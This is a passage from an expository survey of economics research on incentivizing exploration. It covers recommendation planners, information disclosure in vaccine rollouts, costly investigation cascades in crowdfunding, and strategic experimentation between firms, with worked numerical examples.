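| Half, privately, and some may refuse | 100% | 0.70 |
| Everyone | 40% | 0.63 |

Chakarov and colleagues also let the planner send messages other than recommendations. When agents have private information or may break ties either way, the planner can't predict how they will respond to a message, so the revelation principle no longer guarantees that recommendations alone are enough.

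They illustrate such messages with a case where option 1 always pays 0.5 and option 2 pays a fixed amount drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The first agent is indifferent and may choose either. If it chose option 2, the planner sends the second agent the actual payoff. If it chose option 1, the planner sends a random number between 0.5 and 1. A second agent who receives 0.8 can't tell whether this is a real payoff. If it is, option 2 is better, and if it isn't, the two options are equally good in expectation, so option 2 is the only undominated choice. Simply recommending option 2 would also have worked here, since the agent only needs to know that the number is above 0.5.

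### When undominated choices are not good enough

The weaker assumption about agents also makes some problems harder. Suppose agents consider two priors possible and have no view on which is right. Under one, option 1 yields 0 and option 2 yields 0.5. Under the other, these payoffs are reversed. Under both, option 3 yields either 0.25 or 0.55 with equal probability.

If agents accept any undominated recommendation, the planner first recommends option 3. If it pays 0.25, the planner has the next agent try option 1, which reveals the correct prior. But agents who may take any undominated option can stay with option 3 forever, because each of the others might pay nothing. Half the time, this gives them 0.25 when they could have had 0.5.

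Small errors can do even more damage. Suppose option 1 pays 0 or 1 with equal probability, and option 2 pays 0.48 or 0.51, also with equal probability. The prior means are 0.5 and 0.495. Agents who choose exactly will start with option 1, and if it pays 0, the planner can tell the second agent, who will then try option 2. But if agents don't bother to switch for a gain of less than 0.04, all of them may choose option 2 from the start. The planner then never learns what option 1 pays and has no evidence to persuade them to try it. They lose about 0.25 each on average, about six times the error they were willing to tolerate.

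Chakarov and colleagues can limit the loss to roughly the size of the error if each agent believes that all earlier agents chose without error. In their proof, however, the planner pushes agents towards untried options by sending them lists of payoffs that only could have occurred. The guarantee therefore relies on the planner exploiting agents' false beliefs about each other with invented results, which is much harder to defend than pooling.

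If agents instead follow any recommendation that is nearly as good as the alternative, the planner can recommend exploration more often. So the effect of small errors depends on whether agents tend to follow the planner or their own habits when the options are nearly equal. All these results assume fixed payoffs. It remains an open problem how agents who may take any undominated option affect exploration when payoffs are random.

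### Agents who see what their neighbors choose

Agents may also learn from watching each other. In Kremer and colleagues' main example, option 1 pays between −1 and 5, and option 2 pays between −5 and 5. The second agent tries option 2 if option 1 paid 1 or less, and the third tries it if option 1 paid between 1 and 2.46. The third agent might see which option the second chose, but not the payoff. If the second chose option 1 and the third is then told to take option 2, the third knows it is the explorer and refuses.

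*Economic Recommendation Systems* (Bahar, Smorodinsky and Tennenholtz, 2015) presents a policy that can still work despite some observation of this kind. In the same example, the policy uses 25 potential explorers, each assigned a different slice of option 1's positive payoff range. If option 1 paid less than 0, the planner recommends option 2 to all of them. If it paid more, the planner recommends option 2 only to the explorer whose slice contains the payoff. The slices run from 0 to 1, 1 to 1.41, 1.41 to 1.73 and so on, with the nth ending at √n. An explorer who is told to take option 2 then expects both options to pay 0 on average. The last slice ends at 5, the most option 1 can pay, so at least one explorer will try option 2 whatever option 1 paid.

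This still fails if one explorer can see another. An explorer who is told to take option 2 but sees another take option 1 can rule out a payoff below 0, so option 1's payoff must be in that explorer's own slice. The information can also pass through a third person who sees two explorers. If both explorers take option 2, the third person can infer that option 1 paid less than 0 and will copy them. If the third person takes option 1 instead, anyone watching can infer that the payoff was not below 0.

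The planner therefore chooses explorers who can't see each other, and makes sure that nobody else can see two of them. Until it has found enough explorers, it recommends option 1 to everyone else. Each new explorer rules out its neighbors and their neighbors as explorers, so the number of agents the planner must pass over grows with the square of the number of connections. For a line of a million agents with at most 20 connections each, Bahar and colleagues give a bound of 19,200 agents before exploration is complete. With at most 100 connections each, the bound is 480,000. In general, the share of agents who choose the worse option shrinks to zero if the number of connections per agent grows more slowly than the square root of the number of agents.

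A few highly connected agents make this much harder. The planner can allow for them by dividing the bad news about option 1 into portions and moving to a new portion whenever one of them arrives. Each portion has less bad news to balance the good news, so each slice of good news must be thinner. If ten of the million agents are highly connected and the rest have up to 20 connections, the planner needs 275 explorers, and the bound rises from 19,200 to about 219,000.

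If everyone can see everyone's choices, each explorer knows that it is the first. Option 1's average payoff across the cases in which anyone explores must then be at most 0. The planner can reach this limit by having someone explore whenever option 1 paid 1 or less, which happens a third of the time. This is no more exploration than the second agent alone would have provided.

### When neighbors' payoffs are visible too

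The later paper *Recommendation Systems and Self Motivated Users* (Bahar, Smorodinsky and Tennenholtz, 2018) lets each agent see the previous agent's payoff as well. Its example is an inn with one room, where each guest meets the previous guest on arrival. The town has a familiar restaurant and a new one that looks slightly better at first, but whose meals vary. If one guest has a bad meal at the new restaurant, the next may go to the familiar one. The guest after that assumes there was a good reason and does the same, as does every later guest.

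The innkeeper needs reports on many meals to judge the new restaurant. Giving advice only to every second guest doesn't solve the problem, even though those guests never meet. If the third guest hears that the second went to the familiar restaurant, the third can infer that the first probably had a bad meal at the new one.

The innkeeper first lets some guests choose a restaurant without interference. If they all went to the new restaurant and mostly liked it, the innkeeper tosses a biased coin to decide whether to announce this. In every other case, including when the coin lands the other way, the innkeeper announces an experiment. Guests who hear of the experiment therefore can't rule out that the new restaurant has already done well, and the innkeeper sets the coin's bias so that these guests find the two restaurants equally attractive.

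During the experiment, the innkeeper sends a guest to the new restaurant if the previous guest went to the familiar one or had a good meal at the new one. If the previous guest had a bad meal at the new one, the next guest goes to the familiar one. The experiment ends after a fixed number of switches in each direction. That number is the same whether the new restaurant is good or bad, and guests don't know their place in line, so they can't infer the new restaurant's quality from a request to switch.

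The line may end before the experiment does, which would upset this balance, so the innkeeper pays guests a small amount to switch. The total can be as small as the innkeeper likes, but a smaller budget requires more guests. The method handles only two options and one visible predecessor, and Bahar and colleagues take its complexity as a sign that more general cases will be hard.

### Showing agents part of the real record

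A planner can also design a network instead of working around an existing one. Immorlica and colleagues do this by deciding in advance whose reviews each user will see. They also require that anyone who sees a person's review sees every review that person saw. Users, unlike the guests at the inn, then don't have to guess why earlier users chose as they did.

This allows weaker assumptions about agents, who need neither a shared prior nor an understanding of the planner's algorithm. They must expect an untried option to succeed at least a third of the time. With only a few results, they can believe anything, and may, for example, be optimistic about Chinese restaurants and pessimistic about Italian ones. After enough results, their estimate for an option must lie within 1/(16√n) of the average, where n is the number of results. This margin is narrow, only an eighth of the standard error for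 an option that succeeds half the time, so agents with plenty of data must follow the averages closely. Experiments would be needed to show whether people do this.

Focus groups, which are small, separate groups of early users, explore only when their favorite option happens to do badly. Immorlica and colleagues assume that every option fails at least a third of the time. If there are two options and agents need four results before they trust an average, the proof guarantees that at least one group in 243 tries both. If they need ten, the guarantee falls to one in 177,147. The actual share may be much higher.

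The planner must also fix the number of groups before it knows how different the options are. It needs only a few groups if one option is much better, but may need many more if the two are close. Immorlica and colleagues solve this by adding group aggregators, who each see the results from one set of focus groups. If the options differ greatly, all the aggregators see the same one do better and choose it. If the options are close, chance makes different ones look better to different aggregators, whose choices then produce more data on both. The amount of exploration therefore adapts to the results even though the network is fixed.

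More levels of aggregators make exploration more precise, but if each aggregator needed its own groups, the number of groups would multiply with every level. Immorlica and colleagues avoid this by interlacing the levels, so that several aggregators share the same older data. Aggregators can still reach different conclusions as long as enough of them have separate data from the level just below, which is much larger than all earlier levels combined.

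| Design | Regret grows in proportion to | Value for T = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Focus groups only | T^(2/3) | 10,000 |
| One level of aggregators | T^(4/7) | about 2,700 |
| Two levels of aggregators | T^(8/15) | about 1,600 |
| A slowly growing number of levels | T^(1/2) | 1,000 |

The last rate is the best possible, but the table omits constants and logarithmic factors, which can be enormous. With the parameters Immorlica and colleagues use in their proof for one level of aggregators, the aggregators would outnumber the whole line unless the line had more than 10²⁴ agents. Smaller numbers might work in practice, but the theorem doesn't show that they do. The design with focus groups alone is simpler and easier to adjust.

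These designs also tolerate some leaks. Friends and relatives can exchange reviews across groups if each group hears from only a few outsiders and no two groups hear from the same ones. Aggregators can see a limited number of extra reviews, even if they all see the same ones. A leak is dangerous when it reaches everybody early. If the first few diners are celebrities whose opinions everyone hears, there is a fixed positive chance that they settle on the worse restaurant and everybody follows them. The focus groups then stop providing independent evidence, because they all start from the same misleading reviews.

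## Agents who would rather wait for others' results

When Che and Hörner's film platform recommended as many unproven films as viewers would tolerate, only the second group of viewers gained on average, so anyone in the first group would have waited if they could. The models described so far rule out waiting by having each agent choose once, on arrival. But people can put off buying a new device or getting vaccinated, and they have more reason to wait when they expect to learn more from others.

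*Gradual Learning from Incremental Actions* analyzes the incentive to wait when all feedback is public and there is no planner. Acting today speeds up learning for everyone, but an agent who waits can still back out, so too few self-interested agents act early.

A planner who controls the results can weaken the incentive to wait by withholding them, because an agent who waits will then learn less. In the earlier models, withholding results instead made an unpromising option look better.

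### A vaccine that nobody wants to take first

*Optimal Feedback Dynamics Against Free-Riding in Collective Experimentation* (Chen, Eraslan and colleagues, 2024) studies a government that introduces a new vaccine. It cites a survey from the COVID-19 pandemic in which 31 percent of Americans said they would wait to see how a vaccine worked for other people, even if it was approved and free.

Their simplest example has two periods and a large population. Each citizen can take the vaccine in either period or not at all, and nobody minds delay for its own sake. The vaccine is harmful with probability 0.4. Half the citizens value a safe vaccine at 0.6 and the other half at 0.3, and a harmful one is worth 1 less to everybody. Citizens therefore take the vaccine only if the probability of harm is no higher than the value they place on a safe one. At the start, those with the 0.6 valuation would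 take it and the rest would refuse.

If the high-valuation half takes a harmful vaccine in period 1, the government's data have a one-half chance of revealing the harm. The data never indicate that a safe vaccine is harmful. Citizens can't see the data.

Of 70 such vaccines, 28 would be harmful and 42 safe. If high-valuation citizens take them all in period 1, the government detects harm in 14. Of the other 56, 14 are harmful, so the risk falls to 25 percent, which is low enough for low-valuation citizens to accept.

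Suppose the government publishes everything it learns. A high-valuation citizen who takes all 70 vaccines early gets 70 × 0.6 − 28, or 14. One who waits for others' results takes only the 56 without bad news and gets 56 × 0.6 − 14, or 19.6. Everyone in this group has the same incentive to wait, so nobody takes any of the vaccines in period 1 and the government learns nothing. In period 2 they take the vaccines knowing no more than they did at the start.

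If the government commits to publishing nothing, high-valuation citizens have no reason to wait, so they are willing to go first. But low-valuation citizens never learn that the risk has fallen, so they never take the vaccine.

### Making the warning less informative

The best policy lies between these extremes. After bad news, the government always recommends stopping. If there is no bad news, it recommends continuing with probability 5/7 and stopping otherwise.

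The government then recommends continuing with 40 of the 56 vaccines that have had no bad news. Ten of those 40 are harmful. It recommends stopping the other 16 and the 14 it knows are harmful. Of these 30 vaccines, 18, or exactly 60 percent, are harmful.

A high-valuation citizen who waits and follows the advice gets 40 × 0.6 − 10, or 14, the same as from going first. Waiting no longer benefits this group because the warning is too vague to be useful to them. Even after hearing "stop", they would be no worse off taking the vaccine, since the risk equals their valuation. The same advice does help low-valuation citizens, who get 40 × 0.3 − 10, or 2.

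| Policy | High-valuation citizen, over 70 vaccines | Low-valuation citizen, over 70 vaccines |
|---|---|---|
| Full disclosure | 14 | 0 |
| No disclosure | 14 | 0 |
| Continue with probability 5/7 if there is no bad news | 14 | 2 |
| First-best, if citizens had to obey | 14 | 2.8 |

In general, the best probability of continuing, β, makes high-valuation citizens indifferent between going first and waiting:

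v − m = β × Pr(no bad news) × (v − μ)

Here v is their valuation, m is the prior probability of harm, and μ is the probability of harm when no bad news has arrived. In the example, 0.2 = β × 0.8 × 0.35, so β is 5/7. (The 2024 version of the paper prints a solution that would give 5/6, at which these citizens would still wait. The 2025 revision corrects it.)

The government has to be less open when waiting is more tempting. If the high valuation were 0.5 instead of 0.6, β would fall to 1/2. Better monitoring would also lower β, to 5/8 if early use revealed harm three-quarters of the time. The low-valuation citizens would still gain from the better data, getting 4.8 instead of 2.

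Impatience helps the government. If citizens value a payoff in period 2 at no more than 5/7 of the same payoff in period 1, the high-valuation half goes first even under full disclosure, so the government has no reason to withhold information.

### Stopping early and never resuming

Chen and colleagues extend the model to many periods and a continuous range of valuations. The citizens who value the vaccine most take it first, and others follow as the lack of bad news lowers the estimated risk. Chen and colleagues prove that the government needs only two messages, "continue" and "stop", even though it could use more complicated policies, such as pausing for a while or releasing good news late. The government never recommends continuing after bad news, sometimes recommends stopping without any, and never reverses a recommendation to stop.

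To see why it shouldn't resume, suppose the government stopped the 16 vaccines that had no bad news but released them a period later. A high-valuation citizen who waited could then take all 56, and waiting would again be worth 19.6. Patient citizens care about the total chance of an all-clear, not when it comes. If the government ever gives one, it should do so immediately, while more time remains to learn from the people who respond.

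This policy is hard to keep to. After vaccinating the high-valuation citizens, the government is left with 16 vaccines, each safe with probability 75 percent, and the other half of the population would gain from taking them. A benevolent government would want to release them. But if citizens expect this, none of them will go first.

When citizens don't discount the future, the best policy always involves partial disclosure, and the first-best outcome cannot be achieved. Under this policy, a harmful vaccine is almost certain to be stopped given enough time, but a safe one may also be stopped prematurely, in which case nobody finds out that it was safe.

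The rule against resuming has one exception. If side effects take time to appear, new vaccinations may stop until late-arriving data allow them to resume.

### Why a false alarm does less damage than a missed harm

Chen and colleagues recognize that a government cannot realistically toss a coin to decide whether to stop a vaccination campaign, and that people may consider it unethical to knowingly manipulate health information. They suggest that the government instead choose its standards of evidence in advance, so that errors in the testing procedure replace the coin toss. In the example, the procedure should raise a false alarm in 2/7 of the cases where there is no bad news, and should never miss bad news.

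The two kinds of error affect the two groups differently. A false alarm, which stops a vaccine that has produced no bad news, reduces the payoff of a high-valuation citizen who waited by 0.35 on average, but that of a low-valuation citizen by only 0.05. Continuing with a vaccine known to be harmful reduces their payoffs by 0.4 and 0.7 respectively. The government wants to make waiting less attractive to high-valuation citizens while harming low-valuation citizens as little as possible, and false alarms do this far better than continuing with a harmful vaccine.

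Missed harms would not work in the example. The government would have to ignore bad news about all 14 vaccines before anyone was willing to go first, but the low-valuation citizens would stop following its advice once it ignored bad news about more than four.

Chen and colleagues conclude that an overly cautious institution can be useful even when nobody involved is risk-averse. A government that can't commit to a rule might appoint a leader known for caution, or punish failures so severely that officials react to weak warning signs.

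Choosing a less accurate test avoids the coin toss, but the government still withholds something of value. In the example, it stops 12 safe vaccines out of 70. The best defense is that full disclosure would leave nobody better off, because there would be no early users and so nothing to disclose. This defense requires citizens to know that some warnings are false alarms. If they believed the government stopped only harmful vaccines, they would overestimate the value of waiting and nobody would go first.

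### How the answer depends on who is waiting

The case for false alarms depends on agents having different valuations. In *Information Design for Social Learning with Patient Agents*, Lyu and Liao (2025) reach nearly the opposite conclusion for agents who arrive one after another and have the same preferences. Their planner limits what agents learn by recommending adoption too often, and adoption may continue even after bad news. The difference may arise because, with identical agents, a false alarm reduces the payoff of those who choose later by as much as it reduces the value of waiting. It then has no advantage over a missed harm, while continued use at least produces more information.

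The planner in this model keeps recommending the technology until its own belief falls below a threshold. In a seminar on the work, Lyu said this threshold typically starts above the first-best level, then drops below it for a time, and finally returns to it. So the planner is more cautious than the first-best at the beginning and less cautious afterwards.

Agents may also differ in how much they mind waiting. *Dynamic Evidence Disclosure* (Knoepfle and Salmi, 2024) finds that a planner should then disclose bad news openly and delay good news. The delay makes free-riding less attractive, particularly to impatient agents, and the planner doesn't need false alarms.

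Good news therefore needs different treatment when agents can wait. Che and Hörner's platform pooled proven products with unproven ones so that users would keep exploring. Chen and colleagues find that, in a version of the vaccine model where only successes are conclusive, such pooling would give citizens more reason to wait for the news. The best policy instead ends after two periods. If proof of safety has arrived by then, the government may recommend the vaccine to everyone who is left. Otherwise, it stops.

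### When agents must pay to investigate

People can also rely on others without waiting. Glazer, Kremer and Perry (2015), in *Crowd Learning without Herding*, consider agents who act once each, one after another, and can pay to investigate before they choose. An agent who learns that several others have already investigated may decide not to pay. The journal version, *The Wisdom of the Crowd When Acquiring Information Is Costly* (2021), presents this mainly as a problem for crowdfunding platforms, where investors would like to rely on one another's research.

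This planner knows less than the ones described so far, because it sees what each agent chooses but not whether the agent investigated or how the choice turned out. It therefore learns nothing from an agent who merely copies others. Brandl, Huang and Jain (2026) describe a similar conflict, in which precise information about the past helps the current agent avoid a mistake but can reduce what the planner learns from that agent's action.

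Suppose a project is equally likely to be sound or flawed. Investing in a sound project or declining a flawed one is worth 1, and the wrong choice is worth 0. An investigation costs 0.1. It finds an existing flaw half the time and never reports a flaw in a sound project. An investor who thinks a project is sound with probability p gains (1 − p)/2 from investigating, so the investigation is worth its cost only if p is 0.8 or less.

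Suppose the planner publishes every decision on 160 such projects, 80 sound and 80 flawed. The first investor finds 40 of the flaws, the second 20 and the third 10. That leaves 90 projects that still look sound, and 80 of them (89 percent) are. The fourth investor therefore backs all 90 without investigating, and so does every later investor.

This is an information cascade, in which people follow their predecessors and add no information of their own, so mistakes go uncorrected. In the classic version, people ignore private information they already have, whereas here they never acquire any. As a result, ten flawed projects keep attracting money forever.

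Complete secrecy would be worse, because each investor would investigate every project from scratch, for an average payoff of 0.65 per project. Under full disclosure, the fourth and later investors average 0.94.

### How much the planner should hide

The planner would like the fourth investor to investigate, because later investors can also use the results. If the planner values each investor's payoff at 0.9 times the previous one's, finding a flaw is worth 10 in total. The fourth investor's investigation would cost 9 and find five more flaws, worth 50 together.

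But the planner must also recommend investigating some projects that it already knows are flawed. If it announced the known flaws and recommended investigating only the other 90 projects, the investor would realize that three people had found nothing wrong with them, and would invest without looking. If the planner adds ten known flawed projects to the 90, the investor faces 100 projects, of which 80 are sound, and is just willing to investigate.

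Each added project costs 0.6 on average, because the investor wastes 0.1 on the investigation and has a 50% chance of missing the flaw and making an investment that the planner could have prevented. As more flaws are discovered, the planner has to add more of these decoys to keep investors in doubt.

| Investor | Flaws the investigation would find | Total value of finding them | Cost of investigating projects not known to be flawed | Cost of the decoys |
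|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 50 | 9 | 6 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 25 | 8.5 | 9 |
| 6 | 1.25 | 12.5 | 8.3 | 10.5 |
| 7 | 0.6 | 6.3 | 8.1 | 11.3 |

The fifth investigation is still worth its full cost, but the sixth is not. A planner who could give orders wouldn't need decoys and would go on to the sixth. Glazer and colleagues prove that the best policy is always to disclose everything while investors want to investigate anyway, then hide some of what the planner knows, and finally disclose everything again once further investigation is no longer worth the concealment it requires.

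From then on, everyone copies the same decisions, so the policy still ends in a cascade, but by then only 2.5 flawed projects on average remain undetected, instead of ten. Achieving this leaves the fourth and fifth investors worse off. Over the 160 projects, each gets 140 instead of the 150 they would get under full disclosure, while every later investor gets 157.5.

The planner has to conceal information because results favouring one state are stronger evidence than results favouring the other. If they were equally strong, and both states were equally likely at the start, a recommendation to investigate would not reveal which state the earlier results favoured. Investors would follow it, and the planner could reach the first-best without hiding decisive information.

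The planner also doesn't need private messages. In the example, it can publish the first two investors' decisions, then withhold all later ones until the fifth investor has chosen. The third, fourth and fifth investors then know only that the first two found no flaw in a given project. They consider it sound with probability 0.8 and are willing to investigate. The result is the same as with private recommendations, but investors must have no other way to see each other's decisions. A crowdfunding site that displayed a running total of the money invested would reveal them.

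## Experimenters who act repeatedly and watch each other

The citizens and investors in the previous section each make one choice. Firms testing the same new technique in a small group, however, can each try it many times and see whether the others are still trying. Each firm can use its own results later, but in each round it can also leave the trials to the others.

Economists usually study such groups with a model called the exponential bandit. Each agent chooses repeatedly between a safe option and a risky one, which is either good for everyone or bad for everyone. As in Che and Hörner's main model, only a good option produces successes, so a single success is proof. The name refers to the exponentially distributed waiting time before the first success. Cripps, Keller and Rady (2003), in *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits*, found that free-riding keeps experimentation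 inefficiently low in any equilibrium where agents' choices depend only on their current shared belief. (In an equilibrium, no agent would gain by changing its own strategy alone.)

### Two firms that see each other's results

Suppose two firms take turns deciding whether to try a new production method. A trial costs 1. If the method is good, half of all trials succeed, and a success pays 4, so each trial earns 1 on average after its cost. Not trying pays nothing. The method is good with probability 2/3, and each firm values a payoff one round later half as much as the same payoff now.

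A firm that knows the method is good can earn 1 in every later round, which is worth 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1 today. For a firm on its own that thinks the method is good with probability p, one last trial is therefore worth

(2p − 1) + 0.5p × 1 = 2.5p − 1

The bracketed term is the immediate payoff, and the other term is the value of discovering a good method. The firm stops once p falls below 0.4. The first failure lowers p from 0.67 to 0.50 and the second lowers it to 0.33, so the firm stops after two failures.

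A success is worth 1 to the firm that made the trial and 1.41 to the other, which moves next and can use the discovery half a round sooner. A planner who could give orders would count both values and have the firms continue until p fell below 0.31, which takes three failures.

If both firms see every result, they make only two trials between them in any equilibrium, the same number as one firm would make alone. Whichever firm makes the last trial knows that nobody will make another, so it faces the same decision as a firm on its own. They can't stop sooner, because each would then prefer to continue alone. Heidhues, Rady and Strack (2015), in *Strategic experimentation with private payoffs*, proved that when outcomes are public, experimentation ends at the belief where a single agent would stop, even if a mediator helps the agents coordinate. Laboratory experiments are needed to measure how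 strongly real people free-ride.

### When each firm sees only its own results

Renault, Solan and Vieille (2026), in *Strategic experimentation with privately observed payoffs*, keep the agents' choices public but make their outcomes private. If one firm keeps trying the method, the other can't tell whether the first has succeeded or is still exploring.

The example now has an equilibrium with four trials instead of two. Both firms try the method in the first two rounds whatever happens, so neither learns from the other's choices, and each becomes pessimistic only through its own failures. In the third round, the first firm continues only if it has had a success. The second firm sees this choice and responds, and its response reveals its own results.

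The second firm's second trial is the hardest to justify, because the firm will soon learn the results of the first firm's two trials anyway. After one failure of its own, it thinks the method is good with probability 0.5, so the trial breaks even before counting the value of its information. That information matters only if both of the first firm's trials failed, and it is worth 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.06, which is just enough to make the trial worthwhile.

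The first firm could also bluff in the third round by trying again after two failures. The second firm would take this as proof of success and make another trial, whose result the first firm would eventually learn. But the first firm immediately loses 1/3 on average by bluffing, and it waits longer for news about the second firm's earlier trials. Bluffing is worth −0.09 and stopping is worth 0.25, so the firm stops.

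| Arrangement | Trials if all fail | First firm's expected payoff | Second firm's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public outcomes, no delay | 2 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Three trials with shared results, if firms had to obey | 3 | 0.79 | 0.92 |
| Private outcomes | 4 | 0.78 | 0.81 |

Both firms do worse with private outcomes than with public ones, even though they explore more. The fourth trial costs the two firms more than it is worth, and a firm that succeeds in the first round can't tell the other until the third.

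Renault and colleagues prove that private outcomes never lead to fewer trials than public ones. They also bound how many times two agents try a bad option in equilibria where neither randomizes. If the prior is high enough for a lone agent to start, the number of trials is at least the social optimum minus two and at most twice the optimum. The upper limit holds because each agent eventually stops after enough failures of its own, whatever the other does. With more agents, the upper limit is the optimum multiplied by the number of agents.

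These bounds require agents to infer that all of another agent's trials failed when it stops, since a successful agent would never stop. Even then, an equilibrium without randomization may not exist, especially if agents are patient. Suppose the firms value next round's payoff at 0.8 of today's and start with a prior of 0.5. Two trials are still the most they make with public outcomes, and three are still optimal. But the second firm's second trial now loses 1/3 immediately and provides information worth only 1/6, so four trials are no longer an equilibrium. Any equilibrium without randomization would have between two and four trials. When agents randomize, they can stop too early or too late. Renault and colleagues describe one such equilibrium, in which the agents make one, two or three trials when two would be optimal.

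### Trying again in order to look successful

The third-round bluff failed in the example, but the temptation to bluff can rule out stopping early. Renault and colleagues call this an encouragement effect because one agent's trial encourages the other to make one.

Return to the firms that value next round's payoff at half of today's, but lower the prior to 0.56. After one failure, the probability that the method is good falls to 0.389, just below the 0.4 at which a lone firm stops. With public outcomes, the firms therefore make one trial. Suppose they planned to do the same with private outcomes. If the first firm failed and then tried again anyway, the second would conclude that the first trial had succeeded, and would try the method itself. For the first firm, trying again is then worth

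(2p − 1) + 0.5p + 0.125p = 2.625p − 1

The extra term is the value of the second firm's trial. That trial matters only if the first firm's trial fails, and the first firm has to wait another round to use the result. At p = 0.389, the first firm's second attempt is worth −0.03 without the other firm's response and +0.02 with it. The first firm would therefore try again, so stopping after one trial can't be an equilibrium.

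Renault and colleagues call the break-even belief in this calculation, 0.381, the encouragement cut-off. They prove that no agent experiments once its belief is below this cut-off, even if it hopes to mislead the other for several rounds. Two agents also cannot keep encouraging each other forever. If each continues regardless of its results, neither can learn from the other's choices, and each agent's own failures eventually outweigh any hope that the other has succeeded.

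### Agents who agree to report later

Private outcomes help more if agents can talk. In *Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs* (Heidhues, Rady and Strack, 2012), an earlier version of the 2015 article, two agents move at the same time and exchange free messages before each round. They don't have to prove what they say, but they have little reason to lie. The agents don't compete, so a successful agent loses nothing by reporting its success. An agent who falsely claims success persuades the other to use the risky option forever, and then can't learn anything from the other's choices.

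The difficulty is deciding when agents should report. If they report after every round, outcomes are effectively public, and the same free-riding occurs. Heidhues and colleagues have them wait to report until a planner would have stopped the trials.

Suppose a good method succeeds only one time in ten, but a success pays 20, so a trial of a good method still earns 1 on average after its cost. The firms start with a 75 percent prior that the method is good, and they value next round's payoff at 0.9 of today's. If outcomes are public, they stop after a combined 17 or 18 failures. Under the best plan that treats both firms alike, each makes ten trials, for a total of 20.

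The firms can carry out this plan by trying the method for ten rounds and only then telling each other whether they have succeeded. A firm that has seen only its own ten failures still thinks the method is good with probability 51 percent, but that would fall to 27 percent if all 20 failures were public. A trial's expected immediate return covers its cost as long as this probability is above 50 percent, so neither firm gains by skipping one. If a firm does skip a trial, both report at once and share all later results, which leaves the firm that skipped no better off.

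In this example, the method works for priors of about 74 percent or more. For lower priors, Heidhues and colleagues use a stronger threat. If one agent skips a scheduled trial, the second concludes that the first has already succeeded, and uses the risky option forever. The first agent can then learn nothing by watching the second. When rounds are very short, this threat supports the optimum from any prior at which experimentation is worthwhile.

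Renault and colleagues object that this conclusion makes no sense, since a successful agent is the least likely to switch to the safe option. Heidhues and colleagues concede that such beliefs may not be fully convincing, so they also developed the version for higher priors. Renault and colleagues raise another objection that applies even when an agent merely announces a success. In the equilibria of Heidhues and colleagues, the listener keeps believing the announcement even if the speaker then returns to the safe option. A more suspicious listener would stop believing it and return to the safe option too, unless it had succeeded itself. The listener's choice would then reveal its own results, so a false announcement might benefit the speaker.

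### A planner who waits until it has seen enough

A planner can control the timing instead of leaving it to the agents. Cabrera (2018), in *Essays in Learning and Information Design*, studies a planner who sees every choice and outcome, while agents see only their own outcomes and the planner's messages. The messages can depend only on the planner's current belief about the risky option. Cabrera concentrates on policies in which the planner gives all agents the same advice and never recommends more experimentation as the option looks worse.

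When the decisive signal is a success, these restrictions leave the planner only one kind of policy, which is to recommend full experimentation and disclose nothing until its belief has fallen to a chosen cut-off, then disclose everything. Partial disclosure is impossible because the planner must tell agents to continue once it knows of a success, so agents can infer from any lesser recommendation that nobody has succeeded. Cabrera compares the policy to Apple's App Store, which hides an app's reviews until it has enough of them.

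Suppose a risky option, if good, succeeds once per unit of time on average and pays 2 per unit of time, while the safe option pays 1. Two agents discount the future at a rate of 0.5. If outcomes are public, the agents begin to cut back on the risky option when their shared belief that it is good falls to 43 percent, and they stop at 25 percent. Efficiency requires them to continue at full effort until 17 percent. Cabrera's conditions imply that a planner can achieve this efficient outcome if the prior is at least 64 percent. When the planner's belief reaches 17 percent, an agent who has seen only its own failures still has a belief of at least 37.5 percent.

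At 37.5 percent, the risky option yields only 0.75 on average, less than the safe option. Agents continue because each trial moves the planner closer to its cut-off, so they learn everything sooner. The planner can't announce a fixed date for disclosure, because an agent could then stop experimenting and wait for that date without delaying the news.

Each agent contributes only a share of the progress towards the cut-off, and that share shrinks as the group grows. Suppose the prior is 45 percent, so that the risky option yields 0.9 on average and each agent gives up 0.1 per unit of time by experimenting. With ten agents, bringing disclosure forward is worth at most 0.045 per unit of time to the agent who does so at the start, so nobody is willing to experiment at full effort. Cabrera proves that whenever the risky option initially yields less than the safe one, the planner must disclose everything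 from the start if the group is large enough.

The planner can reach the efficient result even with a large group when the prior is favorable. By the same conditions, it needs a prior of about 56 percent with ten agents, compared with 64 percent with two. Each of the ten makes fewer trials before the planner reaches its cut-off, so each sees fewer failures of its own.

If the decisive signal is a failure, delaying disclosure doesn't help within this class of policies. The planner must tell agents to stop once it knows the option is bad, because those who have seen a failure would ignore any other advice. Every agent can therefore infer from a recommendation to experiment that no failure has occurred. The planner can hide information only from agents who aren't experimenting. It can match the result of full disclosure or, for some intermediate priors, do worse by persuading everyone never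 to start. Chen and colleagues' vaccine policy, which also dealt with bad news, relied on random false alarms, but Cabrera's main analysis excludes random messages. Cabrera leaves open whether randomization would help here.

### Results only for those who take part

Under all these policies, agents are tempted to skip the trials and still learn the results. A planner who can see who experiments could remove this temptation by sharing results only with agents who run their share of the trials. Cabrera sketches such a policy, in which the planner announces its belief each round and tells everyone whether to experiment. Anyone who disobeys receives no further information.

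The firms with the one-in-ten success rate show why this works. Suppose both now know all past results and think the method has a 30 percent chance of being good. A firm on its own would already have stopped, but a planner would want both to run one more round of trials.

| What the firm does in the last round | Value to the firm |
|---|---|
| Tries the method and sees only its own result | −0.13 |
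| Tries the method and sees both results | +0.11 |
| Skips the trial and sees the other firm's result | +0.27 |
| Skips the trial and sees nothing | 0 |

If results are public, each firm compares the second row with the third and prefers to skip. If skipping means exclusion, it compares the second row with the fourth and takes part. The planner makes the same comparison, because each firm pays for one trial and gets the results of two. Cabrera argues that agents will therefore experiment exactly when a planner who treats them all alike would want them to, which restores the first-best. Exclusion is more effective in larger groups, because an excluded firm loses more results. In a group of ten, taking part in the same round would be worth 1.36 to each firm.

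The argument is heuristic. Cabrera doubts that internet platforms could use the policy, because they probably can't deny information to their users. The planner must also distinguish real trials from token ones, and an excluded agent must have no other way to learn the results. As with the stopped vaccines, a benevolent planner would also be tempted to relent, and an agent who expected this would skip its trial.

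Agents can also impose conditional access on each other, with no planner to decide when to stop. The preprint of *Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs* (Renault, Solan and Vieille, 2025) describes equilibria in which each agent keeps trying the risky option for an agreed number of rounds because this is the only way to learn the other's results. If one stops early, the other uses the risky option forever, so its choices reveal nothing. Under this threat, the agents can make about 2.3 times as many trials as would be optimal. The threat again depends on an implausible reaction to an agent who stops, but an agent does have reason to run more trials of its own when the other has accumulated more results for it to learn.

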